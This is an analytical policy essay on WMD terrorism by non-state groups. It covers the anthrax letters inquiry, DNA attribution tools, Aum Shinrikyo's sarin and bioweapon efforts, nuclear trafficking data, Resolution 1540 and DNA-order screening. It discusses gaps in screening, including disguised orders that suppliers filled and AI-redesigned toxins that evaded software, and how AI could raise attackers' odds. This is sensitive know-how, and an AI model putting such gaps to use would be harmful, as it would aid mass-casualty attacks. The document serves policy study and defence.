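The anthrax in the letters belonged to the Ames strain, which laboratories around the world used for research. That narrowed the search to places that had the strain, but it varies so little that ordinary tests couldn't distinguish one laboratory's stock from another's. Scientists then noticed that a few of the colonies grown from the anthrax looked unusual, and traced the difference to rare mutations. They developed tests for four of these mutations and checked more than 1,000 samples that the FBI had collected from laboratories.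 Eight samples had all four, and the FBI connected each of them to a single flask, RMR-1029, at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland.

Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, was responsible for the flask. Other people could also get material from it, so agents had to rule them out by ordinary detective work, such as checking who had been in the laboratory at night. Earlier in the inquiry, they had spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and paid a settlement worth about $5.8 million. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the Justice Department concluded that Ivins had acted alone.

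A National Research Council committee reviewed the science at the FBI's request and concluded that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). Somebody had grown the spores again before mailing them, so the flask wasn't the immediate source. The committee didn't contradict the FBI's conclusion about Ivins, and its chair told reporters that the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011).

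The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters was the largest of its kind in American history, and it took place in the country where the letters were mailed. Investigators also had a rare strain to trace and could get samples from nearly everyone who held it. They would have neither advantage after an attack with a common germ taken from soil or a sick animal. If the FBI was right, the anthrax came from the US government's own supply, so there was no foreign state to threaten.

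### Finding the designer of engineered DNA

If a future attack uses an engineered organism, its DNA may help investigators identify who made it, a clue that the anthrax letters lacked. Someone who engineers an organism chooses which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, and laboratories tend to repeat their choices. Software trained on published work can use these patterns to suggest the likely maker of a new sequence.

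Before investigators can trace an attack to its author, they have to know that somebody engineered the organism. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025), the first question is whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and the next, if it wasn't natural, is who created the organism. An American intelligence research program called FELIX worked on detecting engineering. *What are our genetic engineering detection capabilities* reports that the program's teams decided for themselves what counted as engineering, and that the final test included difficult samples, such as a very large plant genome.

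The first public contest in attribution ran from August to October 2020. Competitors received tens of thousands of DNA sequences that more than 1,000 laboratories had deposited in a shared collection. Their programs then had to identify which laboratory had made each of a set of new sequences. *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (2021) reports that the best programs included the right laboratory in their top ten guesses about 95% of the time and ranked it first roughly 80% of the time. Both results were about ten percentage points better than those of earlier programs.

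A list of ten laboratories is useful to investigators, but at least nine of the ten are innocent. The contest also tested the programs on laboratories whose earlier work was in their training data. A program can't recognize the habits of a group that has never shared a design, and may instead name a university whose published designs the group copied. Someone could also deliberately imitate another laboratory.

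Researchers have since tried to trace the tools instead of the people. Design software can leave a signature in the DNA, and Spirgel, Comolli and Guido (2023) trained a program to recognize it in *A Machine Learning Method for Genome Engineering Design Tool Attribution*. This could help identify an unknown group, because police could ask the software company for its list of users. It would help much less if the software were free to download.

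In 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, awarded prizes in a Bio-Attribution Challenge, including special recognition for the fastest analysis and the smallest software. Speed matters during an outbreak, but even a fast program can't trace a sample without something to compare it with.

### Attackers with nothing to lose

Whether attribution deters anyone depends on more than the quality of the evidence. In a simple model, a would-be attacker holds back if

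**chance of punishment × what he would lose > what he expects to gain**

A ruler could lose his country and his life if an attack were traced to him, so even a one-in-ten chance of discovery might deter him. Certain discovery would not deter someone who plans to die in the attack and cares about nobody who could suffer for it.

Most terrorist groups fall somewhere in between. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) suggests that leaders usually want to survive even when they send others to die, and that many groups worry about their reputation. But according to the report, deterrence would probably work badly on groups that hope for a cataclysm, because some of them want retaliation to start a wider war. The report adds that groups without a state sponsor are also less likely to get nuclear material or expertise. This is reassuring only as long as weapons stay hard to make.

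A group whose members are willing to die may still need help from people who aren't. A financier, supplier or sympathetic chemist with a career and a family may refuse to help if he expects the police to trace the attack to him. This deterrent doesn't work against an attacker who needs no help.

Some attackers have something to lose but expect not to be identified. Publicizing successful investigations might discourage them, and Litwak recommends that the United States advertise its ability to trace nuclear material. But anyone who reads about the anthrax inquiry could learn that the FBI took seven years to settle on a suspect.

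Attribution can't deter accidents because nobody chooses to have one, but it can give laboratories a reason to be careful. If an outbreak could be traced to a particular laboratory, its managers would want good locks and trained staff. Very harsh penalties could make things worse, because managers who feared ruin might hide a leak during the first days, when a warning would save the most lives. Soviet officials, for example, hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak.

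### Punishing a state for carelessness

Since some groups can't be deterred, governments have tried to deter the states those groups depend on. For nuclear weapons, these are the states that could give a group material or lose it to theft. When Litwak wrote, 26 states had weapon-grade material in civilian use.

After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President George W. Bush said that the United States would hold "fully accountable" any state that helped terrorists get weapons of mass destruction. President Obama repeated the phrase in 2010. American officials kept the phrase vague so that it would worry other governments without committing the United States to a particular response. According to a 2018 American strategy, quoted in The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*, deterring such support requires the means to "quickly and accurately attribute"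 it.

It is less clear whether the threat of punishment should also cover a state that merely failed to guard its material. A government might spend more on guards and locks if it expected to be punished for a theft. But it would also have a reason to keep quiet when material goes missing, just when other countries could help find it, and it might refuse foreign help with security because accepting would reveal its weaknesses.

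Litwak thinks this tension can be managed but not resolved. In Pakistan, where he considers theft the most likely danger, the United States moved from sanctions toward cooperation after 2001 and spent about $100 million helping to secure the arsenal. He does not find the threat of retaliation against Russia credible, because Russia could answer any attack with a devastating one of its own. To deter a deliberate nuclear sale by North Korea, he thinks Washington should openly threaten to overthrow the regime by non-nuclear means.

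A fairer and probably more useful rule would punish states more severely for concealing a loss than for the loss itself. A state that reported a theft at once and opened its records would get help, while one that hid the theft would be held responsible for what followed. After a nuclear attack, though, the public in the country attacked might not care about the difference.

Holding a state responsible for an attack is harder when the weapon doesn't need state-controlled material. Governments have a duty to stop private individuals from making such weapons, but one with good laws and competent police could still miss three people in a rented room. Bombing its capital afterwards would punish millions of people who knew nothing about the attack. It might also help the attackers, if their aim was to start a war.

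### When the attacker is a small group

In case A, where the weapon needs a scarce, controlled material, the material is evidence of its source, because laboratories can compare it with known stocks and the list of owners is short. Even if the group's members are dead, investigators can find the store they stole from and fix its security before somebody else steals from it. The anthrax inquiry got as far as it did because it resembled this case, in that the strain was rare and the laboratories that held it were known.

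In case B, where the weapon needs traceable goods or services, investigators can work from sales records. The suppliers are easier to deter than the group, since they have licences, customers and money to lose. A DNA supplier that expects police to trace a sequence back to its machines has a reason to check its customers. An attacker can still mislead investigators by paying through a front company or copying another laboratory's style.

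In case C, where ordinary goods and knowledge are enough, there may be no unusual material to trace and no seller who remembers the order. Police would have to rely on witnesses, cameras, phone records and the attacker's own mistakes. Such evidence is often enough to solve ordinary murders, but a disease may spread for weeks before anyone realizes it was an attack, and by then the cameras may have recorded over the footage.

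The link Lieber and Press found between an attack's death toll and the chance of tracing it might also weaken. In their data, killing more than 100 people usually took an organization that intelligence services already knew. If one unknown person could kill that many, investigators would be just as determined but would start with no suspects.

The number of attacks would also matter. Twenty investigations on the scale of the anthrax case would require 182,000 interviews, and suspects would be free to strike again while the investigations continued.

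## What happened when small groups tried to make such weapons?

Investigators have had few such cases to solve. Apart from the anthrax letters, which the FBI blamed on a government scientist, most serious attempts by non-state groups hurt nobody or far fewer people than the plotters wanted. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, came closest to mass killing, and it was far richer than most groups.

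### A sect with a billion dollars

Shoko Asahara, a nearly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga school in the mid-1980s and turned it into Aum Shinrikyo, a religion that expected the end of the world. The sect took over followers' savings and property and ran businesses, including a computer shop. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' staff report *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) estimates that its wealth grew from about $4.3 million in 1989 to more than $1 billion in 1995. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan by then at about 10,000. The sect claimed 50,000 members worldwide.

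In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament. He received about 1,700 of roughly 500,000 votes, and after this humiliation he ordered his followers to make biological weapons. About a dozen leaders committed the worst crimes. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons plants, often without knowing what the plants were for.

The sect shopped abroad through front companies. In 1993 it bought a 500,000-acre sheep farm in Western Australia with a known uranium deposit, and police sources thought one of its leaders wanted the uranium for nuclear weapons. His notes contained the question "how much is a nuclear warhead?". The sect never obtained or built a warhead.

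Australian customs officers searched the sect's delegation that September because it had so much baggage. They seized its chemicals, and a court fined two members about $1,750 each. Australia later refused Asahara another visa, but by then the group had bought replacement chemicals inside the country. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations confirmed that members tested sarin, a nerve agent, on sheep at the farm.

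Some American suppliers were more careful than others. A Connecticut company became suspicious of the sect's order for a machine, worth about $103,000, and contacted export officials. The sect never got the machine. Other firms sold the sect air filters and software. One product had export restrictions for China but not for Japan, so the rules didn't hinder a weapons program in a trusted country.

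### The biological failures

Outsiders know much more about the sect's biological program because of *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study, and his team interviewed former leaders of the sect, including some on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, says that apparently nobody had questioned them in detail about biological weapons before. The Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons, which had hurt people.

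In 1990 sect members drove trucks past two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, spraying what they hoped was botulinum toxin. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't notice. One member nearly drowned in a tank of the liquid but showed no symptoms. Danzig's team estimated that the sect had made about 450 tonnes of the liquid.

The sect tried again with anthrax in 1993, and again it apparently harmed no people. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation for both failures is that the sect never had a dangerous strain. He adds that it would probably have failed even with one, because its members were also bad at growing and spreading bacteria.

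Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had trained in virology and had little experience with bacteria. Leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Asahara eventually concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

### Sarin

The chemical program got much further. The sect dismantled its first chemical facilities after a police scare in 1990 and started work on sarin in 1993. On 27 June 1994 members released the gas in the city of Matsumoto, near a dormitory where three judges were staying. The judges were about to rule in a land fraud case against the sect. The gas killed seven people and made all three judges ill, and the court postponed its ruling.

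On 20 March 1995, members of the sect released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted 12 dead and about 5,500 injured, while Lawfare gives 13 and 6,252. Most people who went to hospital had mild symptoms or none. The sect had made the batch badly and released it crudely, which probably saved many lives. A month later, two men without a chemical weapons program killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb.

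Danzig says the two programs differed because a trained chemist can "follow the recipe", whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The equipment and materials for the chemical work were also easier to buy.

### Why the police did not act earlier

The Japanese police had several chances to uncover the sect's weapons program.

| When | What happened | How the authorities responded |
|---|---|---|
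| November 1989 | Members murdered a lawyer who represented the sect's opponents, along with his wife and baby son | Nobody was charged until 1995 |
| October 1990 | The sect bought land illegally and was building a chemical weapons plant on it | Police arrested three leaders for the land deal but didn't know about the plant |
| Mid-1993 | About 100 people complained of fumes from the sect's Tokyo building | Police collected samples but didn't have them tested until after the subway attack |
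| June 1994 | Sarin attack in Matsumoto | Police suspected a local man who kept chemicals at home |
| July 1994 | A strange smell spread from the sect's compound and plants died nearby | Police left after the sect refused to let them in |

The usual explanation is that the law protected Aum as a religion. Tokyo's government recognized it as a religious corporation in August 1989. A 1947 law, passed in reaction to the old imperial government's persecution of religions, barred the authorities from investigating such a group's "religious activities or doctrine". Officials told the Senate staff that in practice this also made criminal investigations very difficult.

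That can be only part of the answer, because the law didn't protect murder or kidnapping, and police had arrested three leaders over a land deal. Japan also divides its police among prefectures, so no single force was responsible for connecting a lawyer's disappearance in Yokohama with a smell near Mount Fuji. Japan had no specific law against making sarin until April 1995, a month after the subway attack.

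Foreign agencies also overlooked the sect. An American counterterrorism officer told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that it was not "on anybody's radar screen", and the subcommittee's staff noted that US intelligence was concentrating on state programs. But Kyle Olson, an American analyst outside government, wrote in January 1995 that terrorists had carried out the Matsumoto attack and would strike the Tokyo subway next.

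The police still disrupted the weapons program several times, mostly by accident. After the arrests in 1990, the leaders expected a raid and dismantled their plants. In July 1994 the police came to the compound because of the smell, and the sect took apart the truck it had used at Matsumoto. In January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near the compound. The sect destroyed most of its stock, so it had to make the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry.

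Police pressure also helped trigger the subway attack. In March 1995 the leaders learned that police planned to raid them over a kidnapped notary, and they released the gas to delay the raid. Over the following six months, police searched about 300 locations and arrested 398 members. During that time, members still planted cyanide devices in Tokyo stations twice, but killed nobody.

### Three other groups

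The Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru who had founded a commune in Oregon, planned to win a county election in November 1984 by making other voters too sick to go to the polls. As a trial run, they contaminated salad bars in the town of The Dalles with salmonella bacteria bought through the commune's own medical laboratory. The attack made 751 people ill but killed nobody.

Health officials blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. A year later, the guru fell out with his deputies and publicly accused them of the poisoning. Police then found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory. Without that quarrel, the largest bioterrorist attack in American history might still be recorded as food poisoning.

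Al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. Its agents tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s, and one of them later testified that he didn't know whether what they had seen was genuine. In August 2001 Osama bin Laden met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, neither of whom was a bomb designer. According to later American accounts, they told him that the hardest part would be getting the material.

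Al-Qaeda's biological work began in 1999 under Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy. He first relied on a Pakistani government microbiologist, then on a Malaysian with a biochemistry degree. They set up a laboratory near Kandahar but, as far as anyone knows, never obtained a dangerous strain of anthrax. The American invasion of Afghanistan ended the work in late 2001. A US commission later concluded that the program had been further along than intelligence agencies had thought.

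The Islamic State used chlorine and mustard gas in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2017, and one research firm counted at least 52 chemical attacks by late 2016. These attacks killed few people compared with the group's guns and bombs. The Islamic State had oil money, a university's laboratories in Mosul and at least one veteran of Saddam Hussein's chemical program. It ruled millions of people, so it was much closer to a state than to a small cell. Governments could bomb its workshops and capture its specialists, and the attacks ended as it lost its cities.

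A sympathizer acting alone lacked the group's advantages but was also less visible. In June 2018 German police arrested a Tunisian man in Cologne who had made a small amount of the poison ricin. A foreign intelligence service had reportedly noticed his online purchases.

### Nuclear material outside official control

The best record of the nuclear black market is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 countries report voluntarily. It listed 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Of these, 359 (nearly 8%) were likely connected with trafficking or malicious use, 68% probably were not, and the intent in the other 24% was unclear. Likely trafficking or malicious cases have been rarer in recent years. The IAEA (2025) counted three among 147 incidents in 2024.

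Most of these cases are unrelated to bombs, because the database also covers stolen industrial gauges and contaminated scrap metal. According to the agency's fact sheets from the 2010s, about a dozen trafficking cases involved highly enriched uranium and two or three more involved plutonium. If those counts are still roughly right, weapons-usable material accounts for about 4% of the likely trafficking cases and about one in 300 of all incidents.

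The quantities were small too. In each of the two largest known seizures of highly enriched uranium, both in 1994, police recovered just under 3 kg, little more than a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity.

The database can include only cases in which someone caught the material or noticed it was missing. Nuclear security specialists worry that most owners of the seized uranium and plutonium hadn't noticed it was gone until police found it. Material is also least protected during transport. Of 730 thefts or attempted thefts since 1993, more than half happened during authorized transport, and the share has risen to nearly 70% in the past decade, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026).

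### What stopped them?

A lack of material is enough to explain why these groups failed to build nuclear weapons. Aum had a billion dollars and a uranium deposit, and al-Qaeda had money and a sanctuary, but neither is known to have obtained even a fraction of the material needed for a bomb. Controls are partly responsible, since states guard the material and most countries never built plants to make it.

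Aum could have tried to order cultures for its biological weapons from a legitimate collection, but it apparently feared that investigators would trace the order, so it used worse sources. The Rajneeshees bought their bacteria openly through a medical laboratory, which had an ordinary reason to order them. Suppliers' record-keeping therefore seems to have hindered Aum but not the Rajneeshees.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, argues that the main barrier to making biological weapons is skill and the conditions for sharing it. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she finds that a program's success depends on how it organizes and manages people, and that these factors held back Aum and South Africa's small state program as well as larger programs. Secrecy also slows learning because scientists can't talk freely to each other.

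Aum is close to a controlled test of that idea. Its chemical and biological programs had the same leader and funding and faced the same police, yet the chemists had a deadly weapon about a year after starting on sarin, while the biologists failed repeatedly. Disorder at the top can't explain the difference, because it affected both programs. Tacit knowledge probably explains much of it, but easier access to chemical supplies could explain some too, and a single case isn't enough to separate the two effects.

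Internal disorder did make both programs worse. Asahara started and stopped the biological work on a whim, and his followers searched the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine. But their devotion, which made them poor critics, also kept them trying after failures that would have discouraged most people.

Police work delayed Aum's weapons program several times but never stopped it, and stopping al-Qaeda's took military force. The clearest successes came when outsiders noticed purchases, as in Cologne and Connecticut.

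The evidence that the treaties had a direct effect is weakest. The Chemical Weapons Convention wasn't yet in force when Aum made its sarin, and even if it had been, inspectors would have had no reason to visit a religious compound. The treaties may still have helped by making governments unwilling to sell such weapons, so each of these groups had to make its own.

Many other groups did not have to be stopped, because they never tried to make such weapons. Guns and explosives are cheaper and more reliable, and they have killed far more people.

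### Will skill stay scarce?

Experts have repeatedly predicted mass-casualty attacks that did not happen. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recounts that after the Tokyo attack, senior officials and scholars forecast one within five or ten years. A US commission warned in 2008 that an attack, most likely biological, would occur by 2013. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) contrasts that prediction with research on how much hands-on skill making bioweapons requires.

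Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks new technology will do little to change this. George Mason University (2024) summarized her view that new tools, including AI, "themselves require new forms of expertise" to solve the problems they create. The 2025 trial of AI help for beginners is consistent with her view but was too small to settle the matter.

Others read the same history as a warning. Bleek argues that Aum's troubles came as much from its own bungling as from the difficulty of the work, and that later groups may be less inept. Danzig compares the situation to Russian roulette in which "some chambers are loaded" (quoted in CNAS 2011).

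With so few cases, the absence of a catastrophe is not very reassuring by itself. Suppose there have been ten serious attempts at mass killing with these weapons and none has killed a thousand people. That record would be unsurprising even if each attempt had a one in four chance of success, since all ten would fail about 6% of the time. Most of the reassurance has to come from understanding why the groups failed.

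Those reasons give grounds for both reassurance and concern. Bleek describes the hurdles a biological attacker must clear, from getting a dangerous strain to spreading it without falling ill. If there are four hurdles and a group has a 30% chance of clearing each, its overall chance of success is less than 1%. Removing one hurdle raises that only to about 3%, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's doubts about any single new tool. But an adviser that doubled the group's chance at every hurdle would raise its overall chance to 13%, sixteen times the original figure.

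AI could be that kind of adviser, because the same system can answer questions about every stage. It wouldn't make a guru's followers honest with him, but it might let a group work with fewer people, who would have less expertise to share and fewer egos to manage. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is probably right about the past, but her argument will hold in the future only as long as beginners still need other people to teach them.

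## Which existing rules are aimed at groups that are not states?

When Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, Japan had no specific law against doing so, and no international rule in force required one. In 2004, nine years after the group attacked the Tokyo subway, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every country to have such a law. Two nuclear conventions, a long effort to remove bomb material from civilian sites, and national rules on germs and DNA are also aimed at private people.

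### What Resolution 1540 requires

The UN Security Council passed *Resolution 1540 (2004)* a few months after Khan's network came to light. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the resolution binds all UN members, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. It defines a non-state actor as any "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State".

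Governments must not give non-state groups any support in getting or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This rules out teaching them to make a nuclear bomb, which Article I of the NPT, read literally, would allow. Governments must also pass and enforce laws that forbid anyone to make, possess, move or use these weapons, or to help or finance somebody who tries. Finally, they must control the ingredients by tracking and guarding them, policing borders and licensing exports.

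Under these laws, police could arrest both a chemist who makes nerve agent in a rented garage and a friend who knowingly paid the rent. The controls are supposed to make it harder for the chemist to get the ingredients.

The resolution's ban covers any chemical or biological weapon, including those not yet invented, but the "related materials" that governments must control are only those covered by treaties, by arrangements such as the supplier groups' lists, or by a country's own list. If someone invented a new chemical or biological weapon, it would be illegal at once, but its ingredients might be uncontrolled for years. The resolution would not cover a new weapon that was neither nuclear, chemical nor biological.

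### A committee that reads reports

The Council set up a committee of its own 15 members, helped by up to nine experts, to monitor how countries carry out the resolution. The committee asks for reports, suggests improvements and matches countries that need help with countries that offer it. It can't inspect a laboratory or fine a government. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, it is not a sanctions committee and doesn't investigate or prosecute violations.

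The experts record each country's measures in a table called a matrix. An "X" means the committee thinks the country has taken a required step or cited a relevant law, but not necessarily that the country has met the obligation. A blank means only that the committee has no information, so the country may have no law or may not have mentioned it.

| What the committee counts | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
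| Countries that have sent a first report | 185 of 193 | March 2026 |
| Reporting parties that have added information since | 124 | January 2023 |
| Countries with a named contact person | 157 of 193 | March 2026 |
| Experts in post | 6 of 9 | March 2026 |

The figures for 2026 come from Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The number of first reports was already 185 in January 2023, so it hadn't risen in three years. The Council originally asked for these reports within six months.

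All these numbers measure what countries have done on paper, so a country could pass a model law, train no customs officers and still earn an "X". Export controls give a better idea of how slow implementation is. Only six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian association, have passed export-control laws, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), although the Council made them compulsory 22 years ago.

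The committee's first mandate lasted two years. In November 2022 the Council unanimously extended the mandate to 30 November 2032 (United Nations, *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons*, 2022). Davenport (2023), in *UN Security Council Extends 1540 Committee*, calls the process that led to the vote contentious. The committee must finish a full review by December 2027, and asked countries to send updated information by the end of May 2026.

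### Two nuclear conventions

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which took effect in 1987, is older than Resolution 1540 and mainly protected material in transit between countries. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Security* (2026) reprints the convention's definition of nuclear material, which includes plutonium, enriched uranium and natural uranium that is no longer ore.

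The strictest guarding rules in the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material start at 2 kg of plutonium, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Those are a quarter and a fifth of the IAEA's significant quantities, the approximate amounts from which a bomb could be made. A lower threshold is reasonable because a thief might steal more than once. Members must also treat theft of nuclear material as a serious crime. If a thief flees to another member country, that country must prosecute or extradite him.

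Governments agreed on a much broader version in July 2005, but it took effect only on 8 May 2016, after two-thirds of the members had ratified it. It now has 138 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. The amendment extends the rules to nuclear facilities and to material that a country uses, stores or moves at home. According to the IAEA, it also makes sabotage a crime and obliges countries to share information about it.

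This convention has no inspectors either. The IAEA sends experts to review a country's guards and fences only if that country invites them. NTI reports that some parties have refused to be bound by the clause that sends unresolved disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. The biggest gap is that the amended rules cover only peaceful uses, while most of the world's highly enriched uranium is in military hands.

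The nuclear terrorism convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2005, makes it a crime to possess radioactive material intending to kill or injure people or do serious damage. It applies wherever the material came from, including a weapons store. The roughly 120 countries that have joined must prosecute or extradite suspects. The convention helps most when a plot crosses borders, and it generally doesn't apply if the crime, the suspect and the victims are all in one country.

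### Taking the material away

Because guards can fall asleep or take bribes, the United States, often with Russia and the IAEA, has tried since the 1990s to remove highly enriched uranium from civilian sites.

Much of this uranium was fuel that the United States and the Soviet Union had supplied to research reactors in other countries since the 1950s. Engineers first redesign the fuel so the reactor can run on uranium enriched to less than 20%, or the owner shuts the reactor down. The old fuel then goes back to the country that supplied it, which can store or dilute it.

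In 1994 American teams flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of a factory in Kazakhstan. In 2002 Serbian police and soldiers guarded a convoy that took 48 kg from an institute near Belgrade to an aircraft bound for Russia. Nigeria sent its last research-reactor fuel back to China in 2018. American officials then counted it as the 33rd country, not including Taiwan, that no longer had any highly enriched uranium.

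Removing highly enriched uranium works against any adversary because it leaves nothing to steal. Governments don't have to know who might want the uranium, how many such people there are, whether they fear prison or when a war might break out. Libya gave up the last of its highly enriched uranium in 2009, two years before its civil war. Ukraine gave up its last in 2012, and ten years later Russian shells hit an institute in Kharkiv that had held some of it.

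Invented figures can illustrate the benefit. If 100 sites each have a one in 1,000 chance of a theft every year, the chance of at least one theft in 20 years is about 86%. If only 20 of those sites are left, it falls to about 33%. More thieves would raise the risk at the remaining 20 but not at the other 80.

The main limit on removal is that the owner has to agree. Belarus suspended a removal deal in 2011 after the United States imposed sanctions on it, and South Africa has kept about 200 kg of uranium, mostly from its dismantled bombs. Removal also doesn't cover the military stocks of nuclear-armed states, and some of the returned fuel adds to their stores.

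### Licences for dangerous germs

Governments can't do the same with most disease-causing germs, because many also live in soil, animals and sick people. Instead, some countries require laboratories to have permission to keep the most dangerous germs.

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Possessing the bacteria wasn't a crime, so prosecutors could convict him only of fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by tightening the rules on sending such germs, and after the anthrax letters it extended them to possession.

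American laboratories must register before holding any of more than 60 listed germs and toxins. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and government inspectors visit regularly. In Britain, laboratories must tell the Home Office if they hold listed germs, and police can demand better security. Canada and Denmark also have licensing laws.

Licensing would have made Harris's order much harder. It does less to stop insiders, since the scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters had official access to the flask of anthrax spores. Licensing also covers only germs on the list and people who apply for a licence.

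### Screening DNA orders

A group that can't get a germ might try to build it from made-to-order DNA. Companies that sell DNA can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If an order matches, a specialist reviews it and may ask what the DNA is for.

Many of the largest companies have screened voluntarily since 2009 through an industry group, which estimates that its members hold about 80% of the market. They pay for the specialists themselves, while competitors who don't screen can sell faster and more cheaply, which is a strong argument for making screening compulsory.

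As 2026 began, apparently no country legally required every seller to screen every order.

| Place | Holding listed germs | Screening DNA orders |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Registration and FBI checks compulsory | A 2024 policy tied it to federal research money, but the president ordered a replacement in May 2025 |
| Britain | Notification compulsory | Voluntary government guidance since 2024 |
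| European Union | National laws differ | The Commission proposed a compulsory rule in December 2025 |

American officials missed the 90-day deadline for the replacement. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) notes that the US government's July 2025 AI plan also called for screening and customer checks, and that New Zealand was considering rules. But conditions on federal funding don't bind private buyers who use their own money.

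Tests have found serious weaknesses in voluntary screening. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 delivered. The fragments were harmless and the sellers broke no law, but the result suggests that screening would not have stopped a careful buyer.

In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that some screening software no longer recognized them. The software's makers fixed the flaw quickly because the team had reported it to them privately, and the updated software caught about 97% of the redesigned versions that seemed most likely to work. The team tested only computer files and made none of the toxins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous.

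A buyer refused by one DNA company can also try others. If each company independently had a 90% chance of refusing a suspicious buyer, someone who tried ten companies would have a 65% chance of finding one that accepted the order. Unlike members of the supplier groups, DNA sellers have no general duty to warn each other about a refusal. A laboratory with its own DNA-making machine may not need to place an order.

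### Making each state answerable for its people

Except for the voluntary screening, these measures make each state answerable for everyone on its territory, because other governments can't supervise private people there. The amended physical-protection convention places responsibility for guarding nuclear material "entirely" with the state that has it. UNICRI's *1540 Compass* (2024), a UN journal about the resolution, likewise describes each country as taking "full responsibility" for such materials within its borders.

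A weak state may accept that responsibility but be unable to carry it out. In 2022 the Security Council recognized that many countries still needed help with the resolution, according to the United Nations. *1540 Compass* reports that an EU program has offered help with export controls to 53 countries. A set of training slides from after 2016, *Obligations and capacity building*, listed 16 countries that had never submitted a report, including Somalia, Chad and the Central African Republic. Eight UN members still have not submitted one.

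Countries' average performance matters less than it seems, because a group can choose where to work. Suppose 180 countries would each stop a group 90% of the time, and the other 13 would do so only 10% of the time. A group that settled in a country at random would face an 85% chance of being stopped, but one that picked a weak country would face only a 10% chance.

How much a group gains by moving depends on what it needs. In case A, where the weapon needs a scarce material, a poor country with no nuclear industry has none to steal, so the group would still have to smuggle it in. In case B, where the group needs traceable goods, the sellers are mostly in richer countries and could refuse to ship. Couriers can also help stop shipments. UNODA reports that the delivery company DHL told UN officials it screens shipments and customers worldwide, partly against sanctions lists, but a new group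 wouldn't be on those lists.

Help and training don't change what an uncooperative government wants. Under Taliban rule, Afghanistan let al-Qaeda set up a biological laboratory. A government that did this today would violate Resolution 1540, but the resolution's committee could only report on it. Any punishment would need a further Security Council decision, which a permanent member could veto.

Cooperation is poor even inside the committee. The experts need its approval for their activities, and any member can block an activity by objecting. In *The United Kingdom reiterates its call for all states to fully implement* (2025), the UK government complained that "unwarranted objections" had kept the experts away from events where they could have advised countries. The United States blamed one member without naming it. According to Security Council Report, Russia argues that the experts must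 work under the committee's strict direction and that others are trying to expand their role. In March 2026 the committee had no chair because Council members were still negotiating over who would lead the Council's committees.

In case C, where a weapon needs only ordinary goods and knowledge, strong states would have trouble too. They would have no stock to remove, no germ to license and no order to screen. A rich, honest government could meet all its obligations under Resolution 1540 and still know as little as a weak one about what someone was building at home.
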